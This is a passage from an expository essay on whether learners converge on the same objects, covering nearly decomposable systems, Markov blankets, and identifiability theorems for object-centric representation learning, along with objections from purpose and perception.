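A boundary could also satisfy the criterion trivially by winding around every particle the flower touches, so that hardly anything crosses it. Wentworth's remedy is to count the boundary's complexity as part of the summary. That requires a language for describing boundaries, and two learners may have different ones. A difference of a few hundred bits between languages doesn't affect which boundary is chosen when the alternatives are two million bits apart, but it could when they are nearly equal.

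Wentworth acknowledged that he had not formalised the proposal, and suggested trying it on a simulated wave, which takes much less computation than a simulated flower. An even smaller system, from a much older version of the idea, is enough to show how the criterion works.

### Rooms, cubicles and four nodes

In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates its rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room will have nearly the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to measure them, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After a few days, the whole building will be at one temperature.

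Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods it depends on them only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature.

Four nodes are enough to show this. They form two pairs, with a coupling of 1 between the members of a pair and 0.01 between any two nodes from different pairs. Heat flows between two nodes at a rate equal to their coupling times their difference in temperature. Within a pair, the strong link closes the gap from both ends, which contributes 2 to the rate of decay, and the weak links add 0.02. Between pairs, each average moves towards the other at 0.02 times the gap, so the gap closes at twice that rate. After a time t, the remaining fractions are:

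within a pair: e^(−2.02t)  between the pair averages: e^(−0.04t)

Suppose one pair starts at 100 and 60 degrees and the other at 30 and 10. At t = 3, only 0.2% of the difference within each pair remains, but 89% of the difference between the pairs' averages remains. Both nodes in the first pair are within a tenth of a degree of 76.6, and both in the second are that close to 23.4, so the two averages are enough to give all four temperatures to within a tenth of a degree.

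A learner might wrongly pair the 100-degree node with the 30-degree one, and the 60-degree node with the 10-degree one. Its averages start at 65 and 35. By t = 3 both are about 50 degrees, although each group contains two nodes that differ by 53 degrees. The averages leave out the only difference that lasts, which is between the hot pair and the cold pair. If those pairs had swapped starting temperatures, the averages would have been the same, so the learner couldn't tell from them which pair was hot.

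The same system can test Wentworth's criterion. Let the starting temperatures vary independently, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. An observer knows the starting temperatures outside a boundary and, at t = 3, measures the temperatures outside it with a typical error of one degree. The number of bits these readings reveal about the starting temperatures inside depends on the boundary:

| Nodes inside the boundary | Bits revealed outside |
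|---|---|
| One node | 2.3 |
| A true pair | 0.2 |
| One node from each pair | 4.5 |
| Three nodes | 2.3 |
| All four nodes | 0 |

The true pair is a local minimum, since adding or removing a node raises the figure from 0.2 to 2.3 bits. The global minimum is the boundary around everything, which leaves nothing outside to provide information. The criterion therefore uses a local minimum, and a learner needs a starting point.

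The result depends on the interval. Up to about t = 44, a boundary around a true pair reveals less than a boundary around one node. After that, so much heat has passed between the pairs that the boundary around the pair reveals more, and the pair is no longer a local minimum. Pairs are therefore good units for predicting the near future but not the distant future. A cup lasts far longer than the periods over which people usually want to predict its behavior, but this depends on the object and on what people want to predict.

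Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were rare among all conceivable systems but common in nature. He gave the example of chemical bonds. Covalent bonds, which hold atoms together in molecules, have energies of around 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while hydrogen bonds between molecules have energies of around 10. If we ignore every bond weaker than a covalent one, we are left with separate molecules. Similarly, the bonds inside a cup's ceramic are much stronger than anything that attaches the cup to the table.

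He also raised a doubt about his own evidence. If some important complex systems lack this structure, people may largely fail to notice or understand them. He left open whether people can understand the world because it is nearly decomposable, or whether it only looks nearly decomposable because they miss the rest. This doubt weakens claims about what exists more than claims about convergence, because learners that all missed the same things would still agree, though learners with different limits might not.

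### Markov blankets

A more recent version of the argument looks for the variables through which all influence between an object and its surroundings passes. A Markov blanket of some internal variables, in the sense that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, is the smallest set of other variables that makes the inside independent of everything else:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

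This is the mediation condition, with a layer of the world as the mediator. For a cup, the natural candidate for that layer is the surface. Unlike the summary in the flower argument, a blanket doesn't have to be short, and it could include the state of every point on the surface at every moment. Finding a blanket tells us where information crosses a boundary but not how much crosses, which is what Wentworth's criterion concerns.

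Markov blankets became popular as a definition of objects through the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's mathematical framework for describing self-maintaining systems as if they were predicting their surroundings. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) accept that objects have blankets but point out that almost everything else does too. If each node in a grid interacts only with its neighbours, any node at any moment has a blanket made up of its neighbours just before, during and just after that moment, and any arbitrary cluster of nodes also has a blanket.

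Earlier work dealt with this by requiring a blanket always to consist of the same matter. Beck and Ramstead object that this requirement rules out a flame, which moves through its fuel, but accepts any arbitrary stretch of the unburnt fuse. They drop it and let blankets move, which leaves even more candidates. To choose among them, they look for the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system changes. The independence condition therefore doesn't pick out objects on its own. As in the flower argument, much of the selection depends on a preference for short descriptions.

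### How the detection algorithm works and what it found

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm receives measurements of many small elements over time and labels each element at each moment as object, boundary or environment. An element can't go from environment to object without first being part of the boundary. Each label has a small set of large-scale variables that account for the measurements of the elements with that label. The object's and environment's variables can affect each other only through the boundary's variables.

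The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating the labels from the current large-scale variables and re-estimating the variables from the labels, and it adjusts the rules of motion as it goes. The statistical method penalises unnecessary complexity, which favours descriptions with few variables. Different starting points can lead to different answers, so the authors ran each test at least ten times and kept the run that scored best on a standard measure of fit.

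One test was a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which five hanging balls pass motion from one end to the other. An older method with fixed blankets identified one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm most often labelled whichever balls were swinging as the object and the nearly stationary ones as the environment. A ball was in the boundary only when it briefly gained speed in a collision, so the boundary was empty most of the time. In the next most common labelling, the stationary balls were the boundary, a ball swinging on one side was the object, and a ball swinging on the other was the environment.

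Beck and Ramstead say that both answers match the ways people see the toy. In the most common answer, the object is a swing that passes from ball to ball. Neither answer identifies the five steel balls, the clearest objects in the scene. The model had room for only one object, so it couldn't have identified all five, but the result still shows that the simplest division of the motion can be very different from a division into the things present.

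The burning fuse was a better test of objects whose matter changes. In the simulation, 200 flames travelled along a line of fuel particles, and the algorithm was given the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 places and 800 times. It usually labelled the moving reaction zone as the object, with its front and back edges as the boundary. In some runs it labelled the burnt section behind the flame instead, but these runs fitted the data less well. Oddly, the flame's position showed up mainly in the variables for the environment, and the object's own variables tracked little except heat release.

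In the other two tests, it is less clear that the labels pick out objects. The Lorenz attractor is a set of equations whose solution is a single moving point that loops around one region of space for a while and then switches to another. The algorithm labeled the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" during the switch. In a simulation of particles that assemble themselves into something like a cell, the model had room for eleven objects and used five. These were a disordered early state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. The membrane changed label when it grew tail-like structures, so the labels followed stages of development instead of one lasting membrane.

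These simulations are small, and the paper judges their results by whether the labels looked sensible, without measuring agreement with human observers. The paper also says that the algorithm can't be relied on for prediction, because it treats motion as linear and everything else as noise. The fuse simulation shows that an automatic method can find a moving boundary without being told where to look. None of the tests involved several solid things at rest together, where common motion gives no help.

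In *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, Possati (2026) applied a modified version of the method to simulated cups. Each cup was a column of 30 nodes with readings such as temperature and wall thickness, and the program had to satisfy a designer's requirements as well as fit the data. Using the same data from a double-walled cup, the program found a blanket of 3 nodes with requirements suited to espresso and 21 nodes with requirements suited to a travel mug. In another run, the blanket stayed at 2 nodes as the target outer temperature rose from 25 to 76 °C, then jumped to 11 at 80 °C.

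This is weak evidence that purpose determines where a cup's boundary lies. The program rewards blankets that satisfy the requirements, so it was bound to respond to them. It also assigns nodes by comparing their average readings, without directly testing whether the inside and outside are independent. Possati presents the simulations as an illustration of the theory's consistency, not as an empirical test.

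### Blankets in models and blankets in the world

The most prominent criticism of this approach is that a blanket is a feature of a model, and not necessarily of the physical system being modelled. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish "Pearl blankets", which help a modeller to reason about variables, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries. They argue that writers on the free energy principle often treat the first kind as if it were the second. Treating a blanket as a physical boundary requires philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics doesn't establish.

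One of their examples, adapted from Pearl, is a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause movement, and either movement or a power surge may trigger the alarm. The blanket of "movement" in this model is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, if we know that the alarm went off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. If the modeller adds a motion sensor to the model between movement and the alarm, the blanket becomes the burglar, the cat and the sensor. The power surge is no longer part of the blanket, although nothing in the house has changed.

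A modeller has less freedom in choosing where to put the Markov blanket of a cup. If the variables are small patches of space, and only neighbouring patches influence each other, then dividing the patches more finely makes the blanket thinner but doesn't move it far. The blanket's location is therefore roughly settled once someone has singled out the cup. This doesn't show that the cup is the right matter to single out, since half the cup has a blanket too.

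In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) replies to the criticism by denying that there are two kinds of blanket. He compares them to the number 1, which is the same number whether it is placed among the whole numbers or the real numbers, even though it has no immediate neighbour among the reals. He also rejects the demand for metaphysics, arguing that scientific models are useful fictions and that researchers can test a model of a boundary by how well it accounts for the data. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about reality from a modelling tool, but prefer a continuum between the two readings to a sharp split. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling whether minds extend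 beyond the head.

Ramstead's reply gives up the claim that blankets by themselves reveal what exists. This is compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires only that different learners' best models put the boundary in the same place. But defenders of the hypothesis still have to show that they do, and finding a blanket in one model isn't enough. They need evidence about many models of the same scene.

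Other defences of Markov blankets make them less useful for picking out objects. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers critics who said that some interesting systems have no Markov blankets. It claims that, as the number of variables grows, essentially all systems have them in an appropriate sense. It notes that some of the work behind this claim uses "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. If the claim is right, the definition covers candle flames and much else that the critics thought it missed, but it is harder to use blankets to distinguish a cup from an arbitrary lump of cup and table.

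### Magnets, blocks, rope and sand

The premise that objects interact mainly at their surfaces is false for magnets. A magnet under a thin tabletop can drag another along the top. In a model that includes only matter, a magnet's surface is not a Markov blanket, because the interior directly affects distant objects. Adding the magnetic field to the model restores locality, since the field at each point depends on what is next to it.

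The flower argument requires only that little information reaches distant things, so it also applies to magnets, which interact without touching. Far from a magnet, six numbers are enough to describe its effect. Three give its position, and three give the strength and direction of its magnetism. The effects of finer detail fade faster with distance. Local interaction also does better than shared motion at separating the dragged magnets. They keep nearly the same distance apart as they move, so a learner that grouped particles by fixed distances would treat them as one object, even though almost none of the fine structure of one continues into the other.

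In a tower of rigid blocks, everything above a joint affects the block below through the total force and total torque at that joint, which can be summarized in three numbers each. But engineers use the same six numbers to describe the forces at an imaginary cut through a solid beam. So for a tower at rest, counting the numbers needed to summarize the interaction across a boundary doesn't distinguish a real joint from an arbitrary cut.

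Two other features separate the blocks. The first is the persistent structure that mattered for the flower. In a wooden block, the grain runs straight across an imaginary cut but stops at a real joint. The second is the effect of an intervention. Lifting the top block leaves the rest of the tower behind, but lifting the top half of a block brings up the bottom half. Wentworth's causal summary has to account for these effects, so it separates the blocks even if they are perfectly uniform and nobody ever touches them. The learner still has to know what lifting would do, either from experience with similar blocks or by trying it.

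Rope fails in a different way. It has a clear surface, and its fibres hold together far more strongly than they hold to the floor, but a slack rope has no short description because its ends can move independently. The heat example shows that length alone can cause this. In a line of 16 nodes, each with a coupling of 1 to the next, the slowest internal difference decays at a rate of about 0.038, which is slower than the rate of 0.04 at which the two weakly linked pairs came together. A long enough chain takes longer to even out internally than a much weaker link takes to act, so an average no longer summarises it adequately. A learner might still treat a rope as one thing because the rope has no joint at which to divide it, but the learner couldn't track it with six numbers, as it can a cup.

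A grain of sand, a heap and a dune differ in how clearly they are bounded, although ordinary language treats all three as objects. Each grain is as good an object as a cup. A heap on a plate also has a usable boundary, because the sand stops where the plate begins, and the heap's volume and slope predict much of what it will do. A dune in a desert has a clear upper surface but no such boundary underneath. The grains at its base touch the grains below in the same way that they touch those above, so the strength of interaction gives no reason to stop at one level instead of another, and the position of the lower surface seems to be a matter of convention.

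### Eddies

An eddy in a river keeps its form while its water is continually replaced. *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, a dialogue between Wentworth and Lorell, predicts that eddies should have the same kind of natural latents as a teacup, namely a geometry and a trajectory, with some adjustment because eddies aren't rigid. Wentworth goes further and expects the natural structures in fluids to belong to types that human language can already express, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases built from them. He says that finding a natural structure in a fluid that fits none of these types would disprove at least one version of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

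The adjustment for non-rigid things has to be substantial. A teacup's particles keep their distances from one another, but neighbouring bits of water in an eddy drift apart and leave. The pattern of flow around a centre lasts, so the geometry must describe how fast the water at each place moves relative to that centre, whichever water is there.

The flower argument is also weaker for an eddy. A boundary that failed to follow the flower required a much longer summary because the flower has a large, stable arrangement of cells, and an eddy has nothing comparable. If the boundary stays behind while the eddy drifts downstream, the summary must include the eddy's position, size and spin. A boundary that follows the eddy needs the same quantities, because the spin moves the water outside, so following the eddy shortens the summary only a little.

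The flame on the fuse is the closest thing to a test, and there the algorithm did find a moving pattern whose matter changes. But a flame has a front where the fuel ignites and a back where it runs out, whereas an eddy fades gradually into the surrounding water. In an idealised two-dimensional flow without friction, the water around a small eddy circulates at a speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre. The eddy's effect on distant water depends only on the position of its centre and its total strength, and any loop around the eddy gives the same strength as long as it encloses no other eddy. Two learners could therefore draw the eddy's edge in quite different places and still agree on its position and strength.

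## Theorems on recovering objects from images

The arguments so far start from particles or patches of matter, but a learner that gets only pixels has to work out what varies in a scene and which variations belong to the same object. If objects are natural abstractions, different learners should reach the same answer from the images. The underlying variables, called latents, are identifiable when all models that perfectly fit the data agree on them, up to harmless relabelling.

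### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose every image shows two balls. Their heights relative to the middle of the picture, a and b, vary independently with the same bell-curve distribution. Alice's model stores a and b, and Bob's stores two mixtures of them:

s = (a + b)/√2  d = (a − b)/√2

Bob can work out both heights from s and d, so he can draw every image that Alice can. His s and d are also independent and have the same distribution as the heights, so his model produces each image exactly as often as hers. But when either ball rises, both s and d change, so neither describes a single ball.

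*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this problem is general. Any set of two or more independent, continuously varying latents has infinitely many scrambled versions in which every new latent depends on every old one, yet the model fits the images equally well. The theorem covers other distributions besides bell curves, such as heights spread evenly over a range. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even an infinite supply of images would not solve the problem.

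The problem also shows up in practice. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods designed to separate latents such as colour, size and position. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated these latents. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Two runs of the same program could therefore learn quite different latents.

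The theorem allows any function from latents to images, but real scenes may have structure that a learner can exploit. Most of the work on objects assumes that this structure is in the generator, the function that turns a scene's latents into pixels.

### One object per pixel

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes a scene using several slots, each a group of numbers for one object. It imposes two conditions on the generator.

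Compositionality means that no pixel depends on more than one slot. If Iₖ is the set of pixels that change when slot k changes slightly, then Iₖ and Iⱼ do not overlap for any two different slots k and j. The pixels in each set may vary from image to image.

Irreducibility means that no object splits into independent parts. Let the rank of a set of pixels be the number of independent ways in which it can change as the latents change slightly. For every way of dividing one object's pixels into S₁ and S₂, irreducibility requires:

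rank(S₁ and S₂ together) < rank(S₁) + rank(S₂)

For example, suppose three numbers describe a patterned cup in a flat picture: its horizontal position, its vertical position and its tilt. The left and right halves can each change in three independent ways, so each has rank three, but the whole cup also has rank three because the halves share the same three numbers. The cup is irreducible because its rank is less than the sum of its halves' ranks. A pair of spoons that move separately is reducible, because the spoons' ranks add up to exactly the rank of the pair.

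The theorem applies to learners with the same number and size of slots as the generator. If such a learner can convert images to latents and back without loss, and no pixel in its model depends on more than one slot, then each of its slots describes exactly one true object. The order of the objects and the coordinates within each slot may differ from the generator's.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that one of the learner's slots covers pixels from two objects, such as a cup and a spoon with three latents each. If the slot covers the whole cup and some of the spoon, those pixels can change in at least four independent ways, but the slot has only three numbers, so it can produce only three. If it covers only part of each, another slot must draw the rest of the cup. The learner's slots share no pixels, so in its model the rank of the whole cup is the sum of the ranks of its two parts.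 Irreducibility guarantees that this sum exceeds three, but the whole cup can change in only three independent ways in any model that reproduces the images. Both cases are impossible, so each slot covers one object.

Irreducibility is weaker than the redundancy condition for natural latents. Redundancy requires every part to reveal the whole latent, while irreducibility requires only that the parts share some information. A slack rope can therefore count as one object even though it has no short description. A rope of ten rigid segments in a flat picture has twelve latents, two for the position of one end and ten for the angles. Cutting it in the middle gives two halves with a rank of seven each. These add up to fourteen, two more than the whole rope's twelve, because both halves reveal the position of the joint.

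The same arithmetic can join things that most people would separate. Suppose a table's height varies from image to image, and a cup always rests on the table. The cup's pixels depend on its horizontal position and the table's height, so the cup has rank two. The table's pixels depend on its height alone, so the table has rank one. These ranks add up to three, but the pair together has rank two. The cup and table therefore count as one object until the data includes images in which somebody has picked up the cup.

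The theorem allows objects to be correlated, provided that every combination of their latents can occur. Brady and colleagues point out that a coffee cup makes a table more likely to be present, so a method that looked for statistical dependence between pixels could wrongly merge the two. Natural latents required an awkward choice of error threshold for the spoon that moves with its cup three-quarters of the time, but under this theorem the spoon and cup are separate objects because they sometimes move apart.

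To test the theorem, Brady and colleagues trained 180 models on artificial data with two, three or five slots of three numbers each. A small neural network turned each slot into 20 outputs, which stood in for pixels. Every model that reproduced the data accurately and kept its slots' outputs separate recovered the true slots well. Models that failed to keep the outputs separate did worse.

The team also tested three existing kinds of model on 100,000 images of two to four coloured shapes. Models that met the same two requirements more closely recovered the objects better. But the models had 64 latents for scenes that needed at most 20, and some slots carried information about more than one object.

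### When two objects can use the same pixel

If every combination of latents is possible, compositionality implies that no pixel can depend on two different objects, even in different images. Suppose a pixel depends on the cup when the cup is at position A. By compositionality, moving the spoon can't affect that pixel, so the pixel depends on the cup in every scene with the cup at A. If the same pixel also depended on the spoon when the spoon was at B, it would depend on the spoon in every scene with the spoon at B. It would then depend on both objects in the scene with the cup at A and the spoon at B, which compositionality forbids. In the artificial data, no two objects shared a pixel because each slot had its own outputs, but in photographs of moving objects they do.

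One way out is to exclude arrangements in which objects overlap. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, allow the possible arrangements to have almost any shape, as long as they form one connected region. In place of compositionality, they assume that an image is the sum of separate images, one per object:

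image = f₁(slot 1) + f₂(slot 2) + …

A pixel can then show one ball today and the other tomorrow, because the absent ball contributes nothing to it. The theorem also requires each object's image to change nonlinearly enough with its latents, since otherwise Bob's kind of mixture would fit equally well. The theorem extends to images in which the objects' contributions multiply, such as images of overlapping sheets of tinted glass, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

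Lachapelle and colleagues compared additive and unrestricted models on images of two balls moving in a plane. They scored each model out of 100 for how well its slots predicted the positions of the corresponding balls. The additive model scored 92.2 and the unrestricted one 53.9 when the balls moved independently, and 99.9 and 78.1 when their positions were correlated. Both kinds of model reproduced the images accurately, so accurate reproduction did not ensure that a model separated the balls, as the impossibility theorem implies.

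In another test, the balls moved only up and down, and the training images never showed both in the upper half at once. The additive model scored 89.5 on the missing arrangements, and the comparison model scored 73.7. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) also proves that models can handle new combinations of familiar objects, under certain assumptions about how the models draw images.

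Additive models can't represent one opaque object hiding another, since the nearer object replaces the light from the farther one instead of adding to it. The experimenters therefore left out every image in which one ball was behind the other.

### Simple and complex interactions

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the looser idea that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. Moving the front half of a car without the back half destroys the car, but a whole car can drive away without altering the street. A shiny cube may reflect a nearby cylinder, but both keep their shapes.

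They grade interactions by how two latents jointly affect a pixel. At order zero, no pixel depends on both. At order one, a pixel may depend on both, but their effects simply add up. At order two, one latent can change how strongly the pixel responds to the other, as happens when two numbers are multiplied. Their condition is that, for some n, different objects interact at order n at most, while any division of one object's latents into two groups leaves an interaction of order n + 1 between the groups. The image then has this form:

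image = a separate contribution from each object + a polynomial of degree at most n that mixes their latents

The argument for uniqueness resembles the earlier one. If a learner whose slots can interact only up to order n divides the cup between two slots, it can't reproduce the order n + 1 interaction between the cup's parts, so its images come out wrong. Further technical conditions stop the learner from hiding the interaction by choosing different coordinates. Brady and colleagues prove the result for n = 0, 1 and 2, and conjecture that it holds for higher orders. The 2023 theorem is the case n = 0, and the theorem on additive models follows from the case n = 1. The polynomial disappears in both cases, so n = 2 is the lowest order at which objects' contributions can combine in ways other than addition.

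Shadows, reflections and occlusion can satisfy even this relaxed condition only approximately, at any order, because they come and go as objects move. At order two, the interaction between two latents must have the same strength in every arrangement of the scene, but a cylinder's reflection appears in a cube when the cylinder is near and vanishes when it is moved away. Higher orders don't solve the problem, because they let the strength vary only as a polynomial, and a polynomial that is zero over a range of arrangements is zero everywhere.

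The practical method in the 2024 paper adds two penalties to an ordinary image model instead of imposing an exact order. One penalizes pixels that draw on several slots, and the other penalizes the amount of information the slots carry. Brady and colleagues tested the method on Sprites, which contains flat shapes that rarely overlap, and on CLEVR6, which contains rendered scenes with up to six solids that cast shadows and reflect one another. The grouping score measures how well the slots match the true objects' pixels, and the separation score measures how much each pixel depends on a single slot. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

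| Model | Sprites, grouping | Sprites, separation | CLEVR6, grouping | CLEVR6, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Interaction penalty only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Information penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |
| Slot attention, with slots drawn separately | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the information penalty, and on CLEVR6 the interaction penalty alone made both scores worse. This fits the flower and Markov blanket cases, where picking out objects depended in large part on a preference for short descriptions. The slot-attention model in the last row had the highest scores on CLEVR6 but failed to reproduce the reflections.

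### Structure in the latents instead

Other theorems restrict the distribution of the latents instead of the generator. Brady and colleagues put probabilistic slot attention, proposed by Kori and colleagues in 2024, in this group. It builds on the method in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020), in which a network repeatedly updates a set of slots, any of which can hold any object. Restricting the distribution of the latents can be enough to make them identifiable, but unless the generator is also restricted, a model isn't guaranteed to handle new combinations of objects.

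*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) shows how recovering the latents can still fall short of recovering objects. The paper studies a method that learns from pairs of related views, such as neighbouring video frames. The method makes the descriptions of the two views similar while keeping the overall distribution of descriptions close to a bell curve. The theorem assumes that the latents are independent, have the same distribution in both views, and change from one view to the next by a predictable shift plus random noise. If the latents also follow bell curves, the best description is the true latents up to a rotation or reflection, and this guarantee holds for no other distribution.

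The proof compares straight and curved versions of a latent. If a latent has a correlation of ρ between the two views, the part of a description that depends on it quadratically has a correlation of only ρ², and the cubic part only ρ³. Any curved distortion therefore makes the views less similar. Rotations and reflections do not, however, and Bob's s and d are such a transformation of Alice's a and b. The method could therefore return either model, so it recovers all the information about the two balls but may not separate it by ball.

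### What the theorems assume about the world

In every image test of the object theorems, a program drew each scene from a list of separate objects. The theorems also assume a generator with one slot per object. It may seem circular to assume objects in order to prove that learners find them.

The charge is only partly right. The theorems assume that some description of the images meets the conditions, and prove that no other description of the same kind does. Giving a slot to the cup's left half and a patch of table doesn't make them an object, because the cup's right half would need the same position and tilt. Either its pixels would depend on two slots or the model would store those numbers twice. The theorems support the claim that learners agree when such a description exists, but don't show that one exists for real scenes.

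Physics gives some reason to expect that images separate approximately into objects. An opaque cup blocks the light from behind it, so most pixels receive light from a single surface, and the parts of a rigid cup move and turn together. But at the cup's edge, a pixel mixes light from the cup with light from whatever is behind it. And when a lamp brightens the room, every pixel depends on the lamp as well as on the objects.

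A moving camera also changes every pixel, but a learner can handle this by recording each object's position relative to the camera. Under irreducibility, things that never move relative to one another, such as the museum vase and its shelf, then count as one object. A collection of images can therefore replace motion as evidence only if it shows the vase in different places relative to the shelf.

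Even where the conditions hold, agreement about latents doesn't guarantee agreement about boundaries. If a cup casts a shadow on a blank, unchanging table, the shadow's pixels depend only on the cup's slot. Compositionality allows this, and the shadow shares the cup's position, so the cup and its shadow count as one object under the theorem. The test of fixed distances between particles excluded the shadow.

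The object theorems also assume that a model reproduces the images perfectly, which no real learner does. Klindt and colleagues prove a limit on how far off the recovered latents can be when training is slightly imperfect, but their result doesn't cover separating objects. A similar limit for the object theorems would be more useful for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because real scenes meet the theorems' conditions only approximately.

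Finally, the learner needs a suitable number of slots. A learner with one slot big enough for the whole scene could reproduce every image without using two slots to draw one pixel. Lachapelle and colleagues note that a finer division gives a stronger guarantee but can represent fewer kinds of image. They say the best level of division depends on the application, and leave open whether a learner could find it from data. A defender of natural abstraction could reply that the learner should use as many slots as possible without storing any number twice or using two slots to draw one pixel. That would separate the cup from the spoon without splitting either.

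This reply works only once the learner has chosen how much interaction to allow between objects. Suppose two spotlights on a wall move separately but always overlap. They count as one object at order zero, because some pixels always depend on both, but as two at order one, because their light simply adds. Both descriptions can meet the formal condition, each at its own order, and the theorems give no reason to prefer one order to the other.

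## The objection that boundaries depend on purpose, scale and sensors

The theorems on images don't specify how much interaction a learner should allow between objects. If the right amount depends on what the learner is trying to do, then what counts as an object depends on that too. David Marr, who helped to found the computational study of vision, raised this problem in *Vision* (1982). He asked whether a nose is an object, whether a head is one, whether a head is still one when attached to a body, and what to say about a man on horseback. He answered that people can think of any of these as an object or as part of a larger one.

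This dependence on purpose doesn't yet refute the natural abstraction hypothesis. A person thinks of a horse and its rider as two things when asking the rider to dismount, and as one thing when jumping out of their way, so one mind can hold both groupings. The hypothesis would be much weaker if learners with different needs shared few groupings, or if every possible grouping could be justified by some need.

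### Purpose and accurate perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman takes the argument from purpose furthest. In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) argue that evolution favours perceptions that guide useful action, whether or not they resemble the world. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon lets someone open or delete a file that is neither blue nor rectangular. On this view, cups and stones are also icons, and a creature with other needs could have quite different ones.

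A small example shows how evolution can favour less accurate senses. An animal must choose between two pools, each equally likely to hold any whole number of units of water from one to eight. Too little water leaves it thirsty and too much may drown it, so the eight amounts are worth 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its senses can distinguish only two kinds of pool. If they separate the four smaller amounts from the four larger ones, both kinds are worth 2.5 on average, so its senses don't help it choose. If they separate the four middle amounts from the four extreme ones, the two kinds are worth 3.5 and 1.5 on average, and an animal that picks a middle pool whenever it can averages 3. Evolution favours an animal with the second kind of senses, although it cannot tell a nearly dry pool from a flooded one.

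*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) replies that perception must be accurate because the same perceptual system has to serve many goals. A person may want a stick as kindling one day and as a weapon the next, but the stick looks the same both times. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, the difference between useful perception and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals grew.

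Suppose the animal in the pool example also bathes, and fuller pools are better for bathing. The senses that helped it drink are useless for this, because they only separate middle amounts of water from extreme ones, and both average 4.5 units. Three percepts that track the actual amount of water, as low, medium or high, would serve both goals, since the animal could drink from medium pools and bathe in high ones.

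The reply assumes that perception stays the same when goals change, so it does not apply to a learner that could retune its senses for each task, or to a machine built for a single task. It also concerns quantities rather than boundaries. An animal could know the exact depth of water everywhere without having a view on whether two pools joined by a trickle are one pool or two. Extending the argument to objects requires the further premise that many goals involve moving things. An animal that lifts or throws things often needs to know what will come along when it pulls, and that depends on how matter holds together, whatever the animal's goal.

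Purpose can also affect which objects a learner tracks when its memory is limited. A learner that compresses its observations without losing anything can ignore how they will be used, but one that must discard some information should keep whatever matters most to it. A waiter clearing a busy café, for example, might track trays and forget the cups on them. Each tray and its cups still move together as a group. Limited memory gives him a reason to track larger units, but not to treat the left half of one cup and the right half of another as one object.

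Meaningness' *Reasonable ontology* denies that there is any objective, purpose-free list of everyday things, and gives the example of something that is "pretty much" an eggplant. This objection is mainly about kinds rather than boundaries. Two cooks might disagree about whether an odd vegetable counts as an eggplant but still agree about where it ends and the chopping board begins.

A more worrying version of the objection concerns how minds organise what they know. In *Three kinds of ontological foundations*, Wentworth asks why a water bottle seems like a thing and its left half less so. He distinguishes three kinds of answer: those that guarantee translation between learners, those about the structure of the environment, and those about what training does to the inside of a mind. Ideally, he says, all three would pick out the same things. A reader replied that people divide up their concepts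 differently in different contexts, so no fixed set of internal parts is likely to match them. If so, two minds could contain the same information about a scene and still divide it differently from one task to the next. The theorem about translation would still hold, but a network might have no separate component for "the cup".

### Petals, half-flowers and cubic metres of air

Wentworth proposes tracking a flower by looking for a boundary whose summary is shorter than that of any slightly different boundary. A reader pointed out that a petal is also an object, so a program told to follow the flower might follow a petal instead. The reader added that people can refer to "this cubic meter of air", which has no physical boundary.

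Wentworth agreed about the petal, saying that many boundaries are local minima and that people switch between the flower, its parts and its cells depending on the problem. But he denied that any boundary will do. Someone can point to the north half of a flower or to a cubic metre of air, but it isn't clear what would count as the same thing five minutes later. The same cubic metre of air could be whatever then fills that space, the original molecules wherever they are, or a region that has drifted with the wind. He also claimed that no culture has a word for the north half of a flower, though he offered no survey of languages.

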